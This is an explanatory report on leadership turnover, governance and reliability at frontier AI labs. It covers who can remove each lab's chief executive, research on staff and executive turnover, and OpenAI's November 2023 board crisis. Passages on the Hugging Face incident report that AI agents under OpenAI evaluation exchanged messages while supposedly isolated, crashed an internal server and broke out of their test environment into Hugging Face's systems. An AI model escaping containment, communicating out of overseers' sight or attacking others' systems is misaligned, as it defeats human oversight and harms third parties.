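# Leadership stability at frontier AI labs: staff departures, executive reputation and reliability as a partner

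## What a lab's partners depend on and who governs the labs

A frontier lab is a company or division that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the division of Google's parent Alphabet that makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Prominent people have left all four since 2023, and opinions of the people who run them differ sharply. It is less clear whether this should worry the organisations that depend on the labs.

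A "partner" here is anyone with that kind of lasting dependence on a lab. Business customers build products on a lab's models or use the models in their own operations. Cloud providers rent computing power to the labs and often resell the models, so they can lose both rental and resale income. Investors hold shares, and governments both buy from the labs and regulate them. The commitments extend years ahead. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the papers Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. The owners of those buildings and chips depend on Anthropic being solvent when the rent is due.

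Some partners depend on a lab as a strategic supplier, one whose failure or change of policy would stop or badly damage their own work. A law firm that uses a model to tidy its letters can switch within days, but a software company that has spent a year testing its product against one model's quirks cannot. Partners like the software company have the most reason to care about key-person risk, the danger that an organisation fails them because one person or a few people leave.

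### Four parts of reliability

Reliability in an AI lab is at least four things, and a lab can do well on one while failing on another.

A lab's partners most obviously depend on continuity of service, meaning that the model returns an answer when a customer's program sends a request. Outage logs measure this continuity, which depends on data centres, engineers on call and the money to pay for both.

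A lab that answers every request can still withdraw the model a customer has built around, change its behaviour in an update, or raise its price. Labs routinely retire old models, so the customer's main concerns are how much notice the lab gives and how closely the replacement matches the old model.

Reliability also includes keeping promises, both those in contracts and those a lab makes to the public about safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, commits the company to reviewing the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), by a coalition of advocates who opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, noted that the framework had gone 17 months without an update. Customers would not have noticed this from the service. The same advocates also recorded a case in which OpenAI kept a safety promise.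 Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. Customers waiting for that model got it late because OpenAI kept its promise, so these parts of reliability can conflict.

Candour about incidents is the hardest for an outsider to check, since a partner seldom learns what a lab chose not to disclose. A lab may also fail to disclose an incident because it has not noticed its own part in it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then.

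### Five routes from people to reliability

People who treat a departure as a warning usually have one of five mechanisms in mind, but often don't specify which. The distinction matters because each mechanism should leave different evidence.

The most familiar explanation for why departures harm a lab is lost knowledge. Some of what makes a large training run succeed is unwritten and known only to people who have done one before. If this explains the harm, problems should appear in the leaver's own area some months later, and they should be worse when a whole team leaves together. The leaver's new employer should also improve. Retention figures alone can't test this, because they count a hard-to-replace engineer the same as a new recruit. It is also easy to mistake effect for cause. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Google reorganised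 the division after model delays and a string of prominent exits. The exits may have caused the delays, but people also leave projects that are already late.

A lab that loses an internal objector may look better for a while, because releases come sooner and meetings are shorter. The expected signs of the loss are a quietly weakened safety commitment, fewer delays on safety grounds, and eventually an incident that junior staff saw coming but nobody senior acted on. Outage logs would show none of this until very late, if at all.

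A departure can also be a sign of private information. On this view, the resignation reveals a problem the lab already had but doesn't make it worse. If so, departures should cluster before bad news, come from the teams closest to the trouble, and be most informative when the person leaving gives up a lot of money. Later investigations should also find roughly what those who left had hinted at. Persuading someone to stay helps if the harm lies in losing an objector, but if the resignation is only a signal, a retention bonus hides the problem without fixing it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because people also leave for better offers, from exhaustion, or once their shares have made them rich. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced a departure days before the Hugging Face attack, which is equally consistent with signalling and with coincidence.

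Damage to customer relationships is a narrower concern, since it should mainly affect the largest accounts with the most customized terms and should not affect small firms that signed up online. A sales or operating executive often has understandings with customers that were never written into the contract, such as who gets scarce computing capacity first or how firmly the lab will hold to a renewal price. When that executive leaves, the large accounts should face slower answers and reopened negotiations, and some may follow the executive to a rival.

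The last route does not require anyone to leave. A partner may take a leader's reputation for honesty as a guide to whether the lab will keep its word. If reputation is a good guide, labs whose leaders have a documented record of misleading colleagues should also break more promises to partners, especially where no contract binds the lab and the leader has discretion. If reputation mostly reflects gossip and rivalry, there should be no such pattern. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit in September 2026, favours a different kind of evidence. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, advises judging every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results." That advice is sound where such results exist, but a partner signing a five-year agreement has to guess about future behaviour, and reputation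 is one of the few guides available.

### Exit, voice and safety culture

The usual terms for an unhappy employee's options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation declines, its members and customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which is voice. One case in the book was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly despite competition from lorries, although textbook economics would predict that competition would force it to improve. Hirschman argued that easy exit had weakened voice, because the shippers who cared most about good service moved to the roads, and they would have complained the most if they had had no alternative.

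Safety researchers at AI labs are in something like the shippers' position. They can leave easily because their skills are scarce and another lab will often hire them. Many partners find it hard to leave and have only as much voice as their spending gives them. But the threat of exit is also what makes managers listen, so making it harder to leave would not necessarily strengthen objections. People can also combine exit and voice. A researcher who resigns with an open letter uses both at once, and Christiano used them years apart. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on AI safety in government before returning as a director. On joining as a director with a vote, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing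 control of AI to an acceptable level.

Whether voice has any effect depends on safety culture. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 it defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. The panel divided it into two components, a framework that managers are responsible for and the attitudes of staff at every level toward working within it. Applied to an AI lab, safety culture means the habits and priorities that determine whether staff raise safety concerns and whether leaders act on them.

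The definition is useful in practice because a lab can meet one half of it without the other. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology of the Hugging Face incident, a team at OpenAI noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Staff saw the warning signs at each stage but failed to stop the problem, and a headcount of the safety team would not have revealed that failure.

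### Who can remove the chief executive

How much a leader's reputation and internal objections matter depends on who can dismiss the leader. Partners have to rely more on reputation when nobody can overrule the leader, and an objection carries more weight if it can reach someone with the power to act. Each of the four labs had a quite different arrangement in late 2026.

| Lab | Who runs it | Who can dismiss that person | Who controls that decision |
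|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | The board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints the Group's directors; Altman sits on both boards |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder | The board of directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appointed a majority of directors; the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
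| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, with Demis Hassabis as chair | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet | Alphabet's board, which its shareholders elect |
| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive and chairman of its parent, SpaceX | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares | Musk, who owns nearly all of those shares |

OpenAI's commercial business, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27% and appoints no directors. Microsoft was in a similar position in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Confino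 (2023) observed that Microsoft had invested billions and still could not tell OpenAI what to do.

The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is slightly weaker than its power to appoint them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, and Not For Private Gain's *November update* describes the right to fire as non-exclusive. The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* counted eleven directors on the Foundation's board in October 2026, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board, so nine directors were supervising themselves.

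Those two outsiders cannot vote at the Group, where dismissing Altman would take five of the nine, but they could still help remove him. On the Foundation's board, they could join four of the nine to make six out of eleven, enough to replace the Group's directors with people who would dismiss him (assuming both boards decide by simple majority and the Group has no other directors). Two of the nine head companies that are OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were appointed in July, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI's website profiles both companies as users of its products. Their seats give two partners an unusual degree of influence over OpenAI and create a possible conflict of interest.

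Formal power and daily management have also become separate at OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the company's president, Greg Brockman, as running day-to-day operations by August while Altman kept the title of chief executive. Altman still headed the company on 27 November, when Stoian (2026), in *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*, wrote about his Thanksgiving message. The larger uncertainty is a stock market listing, which OpenAI may attempt in 2027. The memorandum provides some protection, though much less than a veto would, by requiring the nonprofit to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right of appointment.

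Anthropic's arrangement initially looked simpler. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a special class of shares that would let a group of trustees elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and finally three. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. Anthropic announced that directors elected by the Trust became a majority of the board with the appointment of the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan. The five trustees might therefore be able to replace Dario Amodei through the directors they elect.

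Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, complicates that conclusion. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely through a single "Class F" share, with the power to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust takes over only once enough founders have left. Each founder's departure therefore brings the company closer to control by the trustees, and a partner that signed up because it trusted the founders could find the company governed differently without any change to the contract. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees are the right people for the job, judging the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

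Google DeepMind has no comparable governance arrangements because it is a division of a larger company. On 5 August 2026 Pichai told its staff about a new structure in a message that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it since, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Kavukcuoglu took over running the division. *Alphabet AI Shakeup*, from the Indian news agency ANI (2026), reports that the same announcement covered the departure of Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. Pichai did not need a vote of outside trustees or a regulator's consent. He answers to Alphabet's board, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the shareholder votes. Customers' contracts are with Google, so the head of the lab matters less to them than it would at a company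 that sells only AI.

Elon Musk is both chief executive and controlling shareholder of xAI. The company became part of SpaceX, his rocket maker, in a merger that Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) presented as a rescue. SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share. Before the offering, Musk owned 93.6% of Class B and held 85.1% of all the votes, as investingLive (2026) reported from the filing. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. A customer of xAI therefore has little reason to fear that a board will suddenly dismiss the chief executive, but no director or outside shareholder can replace Musk if he breaks a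 promise to that customer.

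## What studies of other companies say about staff and executive turnover

Few companies have a chief executive whom nobody can remove, as xAI does with Musk. Most companies eventually replace their leaders, and all of them lose staff, so researchers have had thousands of departures to study. Hardly any of this research concerns AI labs, but if labs behave like other companies, the departures of 2023 to 2026 should have had roughly the effects found elsewhere.

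### Staff turnover

The usual measure of staff turnover is the attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year. Researchers divide it into voluntary turnover (people who choose to leave) and involuntary turnover (people the employer dismisses or makes redundant). More than a hundred studies have compared attrition with some measure of performance. Meta-analyses combine such results into an average correlation, a number between −1 and 1 where 0 means no relationship.

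Park and Shaw (2013), in *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance*, found a correlation of about −0.15 between attrition and performance, so companies that lose more people tend to do slightly worse. The correlation for dismissals alone was close to zero. Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, pooled 48 samples and found an overall correlation of −0.03. The correlation was stronger for managers, and stronger still in studies that measured customer service or quality and safety.

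All of these correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between companies that it accounts for, so a correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4%. The last column of the table shows how often, in a randomly chosen pair of companies, the one with higher attrition also performs worse, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. With no correlation, the figure would be 50%.

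| What researchers compared | Correlation | Share of variation | Higher attrition, worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition and performance overall (Park and Shaw) | −0.15 | 2.3% | 55% |
| Attrition and performance overall (Hancock and colleagues) | −0.03 | 0.1% | 51% |
| Managers' attrition and performance | −0.08 | 0.6% | 53% |
| Attrition and customer service | −0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |
| Attrition and quality or safety | −0.12 | 1.4% | 54% |

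On this evidence, a partner that avoided the lab with more departures would avoid the one with worse quality and safety 54 times in 100. That is barely better than guessing, but even a slightly higher chance of a serious failure can matter a great deal to a hospital or a government. The pattern across the rows is more useful than any single figure. Hancock and colleagues also found that turnover affects financial results through more immediate outcomes, such as service. If the same is true of labs, a partner should check for slow support and faulty releases well before it checks revenue.

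A correlation of −0.12 would be very hard to confirm among AI labs. By the usual statistical standards, detecting one that small takes more than 500 companies, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. Factories and nursing homes can also count defects or accidents every month, whereas serious safety failures at a lab are rare and may come to light late. Individual cases can show how a particular departure did harm, but they can't establish the average effect of departures.

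The gap between −0.15 and −0.03 probably arose partly because the researchers pooled different studies. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2017) compared three meta-analyses published in 2013 and found more than 90 papers that only one of the three had included. In its own larger set of 159 studies, with 2,149 separate results, higher turnover was still associated with worse performance overall, and the relationship was more negative when managers were among those leaving. The paper also found evidence that some departures prompt others.

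Their larger analysis also suggested that the relationship is curved, so the harm from one more departure depends on how many people are already leaving. Researchers have proposed different curves. In one, a little turnover may help a company by bringing in new people and ideas, and the harm starts only beyond some point. In another, the earliest losses may do the most damage, because a company that already loses many people has learned to cope. A partner would interpret a sudden rise in attrition at a stable lab quite differently depending on the curve, but neither curve is well enough established to rely on.

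The near-zero result for dismissals is presumably because the benefit of removing people who did their jobs badly offsets the disruption. This does not apply when a lab dismisses a capable researcher for raising objections.

### When trouble causes the departures

Even the small correlations in the table may overstate how much departures harm a company. Trouble at a company also causes people to leave (reverse causation), as model delays may have done at Google DeepMind, so turnover and poor results would be correlated even if turnover did no harm. Something else can also cause both. For example, a lab that abandons a research programme is likely to lose the people who worked on it, and the same change of plan may delay its next model.

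The effects of turnover are hardest to isolate for chief executives, because poor performance can itself cause them to be fired. *Communication within Firms* (Impink, Prat and Sadun, 2021) looked up why the leaders of 102 companies had left and found that 20% had lost their jobs over poor performance. A 2015 comparison by Izumi and Kwon, cited in *Till Death Do Us Part* (DeStefano, Ito and colleagues, 2023), found that returns on assets fell before forced exits in both the United States and Japan, then recovered only in the United States. The American recovery doesn't show that firing the chief executive improves a company, because some of those companies may have been at a low point and would have recovered anyway.

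A partner that only wants a warning of trouble might not care whether departures cause the trouble or result from it. But the partner learns nothing new from a departure if the trouble is already public. And if the departure would only be a symptom, making a contract conditional on a named person staying does not help.

Researchers study sudden deaths to separate the effect of losing a leader from the reasons leaders leave. Executives choose when to resign, often knowing results that outsiders haven't seen, but an unexpected death is unrelated to the company's performance. If companies change after such a death in ways that similar companies don't, the loss of the leader is the likely cause.

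DeStefano and colleagues applied this idea to Japan. They searched business newspapers from 2007 to 2019 and found 258 chief executives who had left because of sudden death (99) or illness (159). They dropped 41 who were over 70, since those leaders might already have been preparing to retire, and checked by hand for suicides and illnesses that work stress could have caused. Matching the names to company records left 116 affected firms. In their strictest comparison, they matched 89 of these with unaffected firms of similar size, productivity and industry. Including illnesses makes the design less clean than using deaths alone, but there were too few deaths to leave illnesses out.

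Deaths are better evidence than resignations on whether losing a leader harms a company. Studies of deaths can measure the effect of lost knowledge and relationships, but not the value of a resignation as a warning to a lab's partner, because a death doesn't reveal what the executive privately knew. An executive who resigns can also join a rival, which could add to the harm, or answer a successor's questions, which could reduce it. A resignation at an AI lab could therefore do more or less harm than a comparable death.

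### The lab as a supplier

A lab's customers are in the same position as the Japanese firms' customers, who hardly changed their behaviour. DeStefano and colleagues found that firms losing a chief executive did not gain or lose customers at an unusual rate, and that the firms' sales, employment and productivity did not change significantly after one year or five. But the estimates are imprecise because so few firms were affected. The five-year estimate for sales is consistent with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 11%, so it rules out a collapse but not a moderate decline.

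Research on a much larger number of ordinary successions found a similar long-term result. *Marketing Executives' Turnover and Firm Performance* (Vaid, Ahearne and Krause, 2021) cites a meta-analysis by Schepker and colleagues of 13,578 changes of chief executive between 1972 and 2013. These changes hurt performance in the short term but had no significant direct effect on it in the long term.

A change of chief executive may do short-term harm partly because people inside the company talk to each other less. Impink and colleagues obtained records of emails and meetings, though not their contents, from an email provider for their 102 companies, which averaged about 6,500 users each. In the version published in 2025, they reported that communication fell by 20% after a change of chief executive, and about five months later rose to 20% above its original level. Most of the increase was between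 departments and between managers and their staff. Their earlier draft gave a 10% fall and a 33% rise, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. They also warned that they could not separate the effect of the new leader from whatever else was happening at the company.

People hold extra meetings when they are confused as well as when they have a plan, so more communication isn't always a good sign. If a lab is like the companies in the study, it should answer unusual requests most slowly in roughly the first few months after a change in top leadership, which a partner can test. Recovery was faster when the new chief executive came from inside the company, and slower when many directors and senior managers also left.

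Evidence does show some harm when executives who deal with customers leave. Vaid, Ahearne and colleagues (2023), in *Customer-related executive leadership turnover and firm performance*, studied these exits at US public companies from 2004 to 2016. They estimated that an exit reduced return on assets by between 0.02% and 0.19%. For a company with about $3 billion in annual profit, they put the loss at more than $28 million, or slightly under 1% of that profit. The harm was greater when other executives were also choosing to leave.

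Because these exits were not deaths, poor results may have caused them rather than the other way round. The working version of the study took account of each company's past performance, but it also cited earlier research in which poor results preceded the departure of chief marketing officers. An executive may also see a bad year coming and leave before it shows in any accounts. The estimate should perhaps be treated as an upper limit on the average harm, though a very large customer with unwritten understandings could lose much more.

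Some customers may benefit when their sales contact leaves. Schmitz and Friess (2019) argue in *How to Protect B2B Customer Relationships After Sales Staff Departures* that a replacement who asks afresh what a customer needs can increase sales, if the existing relationship had left room for improvement and a suitable replacement is available. They strongly caution managers against breaking up relationships on purpose. Their result concerns the seller's revenue, which is not quite the same as the customer's interest. A new account manager at a lab might find a better use for the lab's models, or might just sell the customer more of them.

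Li and Ye (2023), in *Do Supply Chains Play a Corporate Governance Role?*, found that customers sometimes cut ties with suppliers that showed signs of poor governance, such as chasing short-term earnings. But those suppliers depended on their customers. A software company that has built its product around one lab's model depends on its supplier instead, and can threaten to leave only if it has another model to switch to.

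### The lab as a buyer of computing

Labs also buy chips, cloud services and data centre space on an enormous scale, and the evidence gives these suppliers more cause for concern. The Japanese firms that lost a chief executive kept their customers but replaced more of their suppliers. In the first year they dropped about a third more suppliers than similar firms did, and added about a third more new ones. Over five years they dropped about two-thirds more and added about 50% more. The total number hardly changed, so the new leaders were replacing suppliers, not buying from fewer of them. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of personal relationships between senior managers.

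Intintoli, Serfling and Shaikh (2017), in *CEO Turnovers and Disruptions in Customer–Supplier Relationships*, found that American suppliers' sales to a major customer fell substantially after the customer changed its chief executive, and that the suppliers' financial performance then worsened. A supplier's share price tended to drop when the customer announced the departure. A 2014 version of the paper put the average loss at $21.2 million. *Customer CEO Turnover and Supply Chain Contract Renegotiations*, a conference paper, reported a 10% fall in sales to the customer and an 8.3% fall in the supplier's profitability. It also found that new chief executives paid suppliers faster in return for lower prices, with the terms depending on which side had more bargaining power.

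The effects on suppliers were milder in Japan. Firms whose largest customer lost its chief executive cut their staff by about 1.5% and their purchases of materials by about 5% in the first year, but their sales did not fall significantly, and most of the effects had faded within five years. The difference may be due to why the leader left. Intintoli and colleagues traced much of the American loss to new chief executives selling off parts of the business. Boards often hire a new leader because they want that kind of change, which is not the reason for a new appointment when the previous leader has just died.

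An AI lab has few divisions to sell, but a new leader could cancel a data centre project or move training to another company's chips. The 2014 version of the American study found smaller losses where switching would have been costly for the customer, and larger losses where the supplier had invested specifically in the relationship. A data centre built for one lab fits both descriptions. The lab can't easily move, especially under a long lease like those in Anthropic's filing, and the owner can't easily find another tenant of that size. Contracts therefore probably matter more than personal relationships, at least while the lab can pay.

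Suppliers also pay attention to who the new leader is. In *CEO Personality Traits and Relationship-specific Investments in Supply Chain Relationships*, Rava describes research with three colleagues that inferred chief executives' personalities from their unscripted remarks on earnings calls. When a customer's new leader scored lower on extraversion, openness and agreeableness, suppliers matched their research spending less closely to the customer's. The reaction was weaker when the customer was large, as the leading labs are. This is evidence that businesses act on a leader's perceived character, but not that they are right to do so. Relationships lasted longer with customers whose leaders scored higher on some of these traits, but that could be because suppliers preferred such leaders.

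### Founders and small research teams

Sales and supplier counts mostly describe a company's present business. A lab's partners also depend on the model it will release in two years, and the evidence on how founders affect innovation is more worrying. Lee, Kim and Bae, in *Founder CEOs and innovation* (2020), studied US listed companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. When a professional manager replaced a founder, the company's citation-weighted patent count, which gives more weight to patents that later patents cite, fell by 43.8%. The fall remained after the researchers accounted for research spending. A summary from Hong Kong Baptist University, *From the iPad and the iPhone to a… watch. What happened?*, adds that after the founder's death, inventors often left for more innovative companies.

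That fall is far steeper than the 10% drop in sales that suppliers suffered when a customer changed its chief executive, but it concerns only innovation. Fitzgerald (2022), in *Til Death Do Us Part*, describes research on founders' overall performance as divided. Some studies credit founders with more innovation, while others find that they manage poorly or use their secure position to enrich themselves. Jenter (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, helps to explain the disagreement by showing that share prices rose sharply after some chief executives' deaths and fell sharply after others, and that the direction predicted how the company's operating performance would change. Investors evidently thought that some companies were better off without their leader, and were often right. A partner would therefore need to assess the particular founder before treating a departure as bad news.

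Patents are a poor guide to an AI lab because labs keep many of their methods secret and much of what improves a model is never patented. The more general prediction worth testing is that a founder's exit doesn't affect current service but weakens research later and draws other researchers away.

Research on inventors is more relevant to a lab's technical staff. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records to follow the collaborators of inventors who died young. An earlier version of the paper counted 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after a death, the collaborators' citation-weighted patents were 15% lower than they would otherwise have been, and their earnings were 4% lower. The paper ruled out disruption at the company as the main explanation. The loss was concentrated in close-knit teams, whose members had become more useful to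 each other the longer they worked together.

Teams that leave together keep much of this value. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that US inventors who relied on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But people who had worked together often moved to the same new company and became more productive there. This implies that an AI lab is hurt more by losing a whole team to a rival than by losing the same number of people from different teams, because the rival gains what the lab has lost. A customer that can switch to the rival, however, might lose nothing.

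Averages from ordinary companies are least useful here. A lab of several thousand people could lose ten researchers without visibly changing its attrition rate, yet those ten might be the only people who knew how to fix a certain kind of training failure. But a large training run needs many more people than a typical patent, which should spread the knowledge more widely. Rival labs also bid so heavily for researchers that a resignation may reflect the rival's offer more than conditions at the lab the researcher left.

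The loss measured in the inventor study lasted for years, and eight years have not yet passed since any of the departures from 2023 to 2026. If a lab's research still looks strong two years after a team leaves, that is only weak evidence that the departure did no harm.

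## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night. Before the board agreed, almost all of the company's staff threatened to quit together and join its largest investor. The research on inventors suggests that losing a whole team to one rival does more harm than losing the same people separately, so OpenAI's partners had good reason to worry.

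### Five days

Four of the board's six members made the decision without the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no example. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition."

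The board had told Murati of its decision only the night before. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed exhibits from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and found that Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud provider. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman but wanted to keep as president, resigned within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

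By Saturday night Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to take on OpenAI's staff, and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that the company had estimated that hiring them would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. Spread evenly over about 770 employees, that is more than $32 million each.

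On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They said they might join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also alleged that the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The other three directors held out against the demands for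 another day.

Under Tuesday's agreement, Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. D'Angelo stayed as a director, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replaced them, with Taylor as chairman. Brockman and Murati went back to their old jobs, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

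### Why legal control was not enough

On paper the directors were in a strong position, because OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the business. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that the directors owed their duty to the charity's mission of developing safe AI that benefits humanity, and that the independent directors held no shares. Mergers and changes to the company's structure needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft, which had pledged about $13 billion, could therefore block those decisions, but it could not block the board's choice of chief executive.

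The board had the right to choose a chief executive, and it controlled OpenAI's legal entities and their assets, but it could not make anyone come to work, and its right meant little if the staff left. An employee who resigns in protest usually faces at least a job search and often loses unvested shares. Microsoft's offer removed most of that burden for everybody at once, and the letter showed each signatory that nearly all the others were prepared to leave as well. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credits the job guarantee with forcing the board's hand. Hirschman had described how the threat of leaving ("exit") gives force to complaints ("voice"), and here employees used that threat against the directors whose job was to supervise the company.

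The letter does not show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many out of anger at the board's conduct, and how many to protect their shares. OpenAI was arranging a deal that valued it at more than $85 billion, and a collapse would have left those shares worth very little. The signers' motives matter for judging key-person risk because, if money was the main one, the staff might have accepted another chief executive who could complete the deal.

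Few other partners could have offered to hire OpenAI's researchers as Microsoft did. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the researchers could expect to continue much the same work. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing," and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor.

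Microsoft also had a say in who joined OpenAI's board afterwards. On the Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. According to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, Nadella opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Nadella later testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board was free to ignore the advice. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. The British competition authority investigated whether the episode had given Microsoft control of OpenAI. It concluded in 2025 that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not fully control it (BBC, *UK competition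 watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*).

### How customers reacted

Over the first weekend, more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic, and others approached Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, according to the technology news site The Information. The figure came from one unnamed person, and an enquiry didn't commit a customer to switching. The number was also small compared with OpenAI's customer base, which the company said that month included nine in ten Fortune 500 companies (about 450). But these customers were reacting to a change in leadership before anything had happened to the service. One of them, Charlie Dolan of DSQ Solutions, was considering a switch and said the firm had chosen OpenAI for its "perceived stability" (Business Insider, cited in Lazzaro, 2023, *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs*).

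Many customers also considered Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which offered its own copies of OpenAI's models. By moving there, a customer could stop depending on OpenAI's management but keep the model its product was built around, which avoided most of the usual work of switching. Microsoft stood to gain from those moves, which reduced its own risk.

Rivals' sales teams probably prompted some of the interest in them. Google matched OpenAI's prices and offered credits for its cloud services, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Rivals Move To Exploit Leadership Turmoil*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Amazon set up a team to answer questions from OpenAI's customers.

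Industry analysts were calmer than the customers. Alexander Kirss of the research firm Gartner said that companies should plan for the loss of any critical supplier, although their contracts rarely cover a change of chief executive (Wahba, 2023, *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny*). Rowan Curran of Forrester, another research firm, told CIO Dive (2023) that nothing known so far implied a fault in OpenAI's technology and that it was too early to predict the long-term effects. Arun Chandrasekaran, also of Gartner, thought customers needed to find out what the new OpenAI stood for, and expected some to lean towards Microsoft. The advice was reasonable, but a company with no backup on Friday could hardly have built and tested one by Tuesday.

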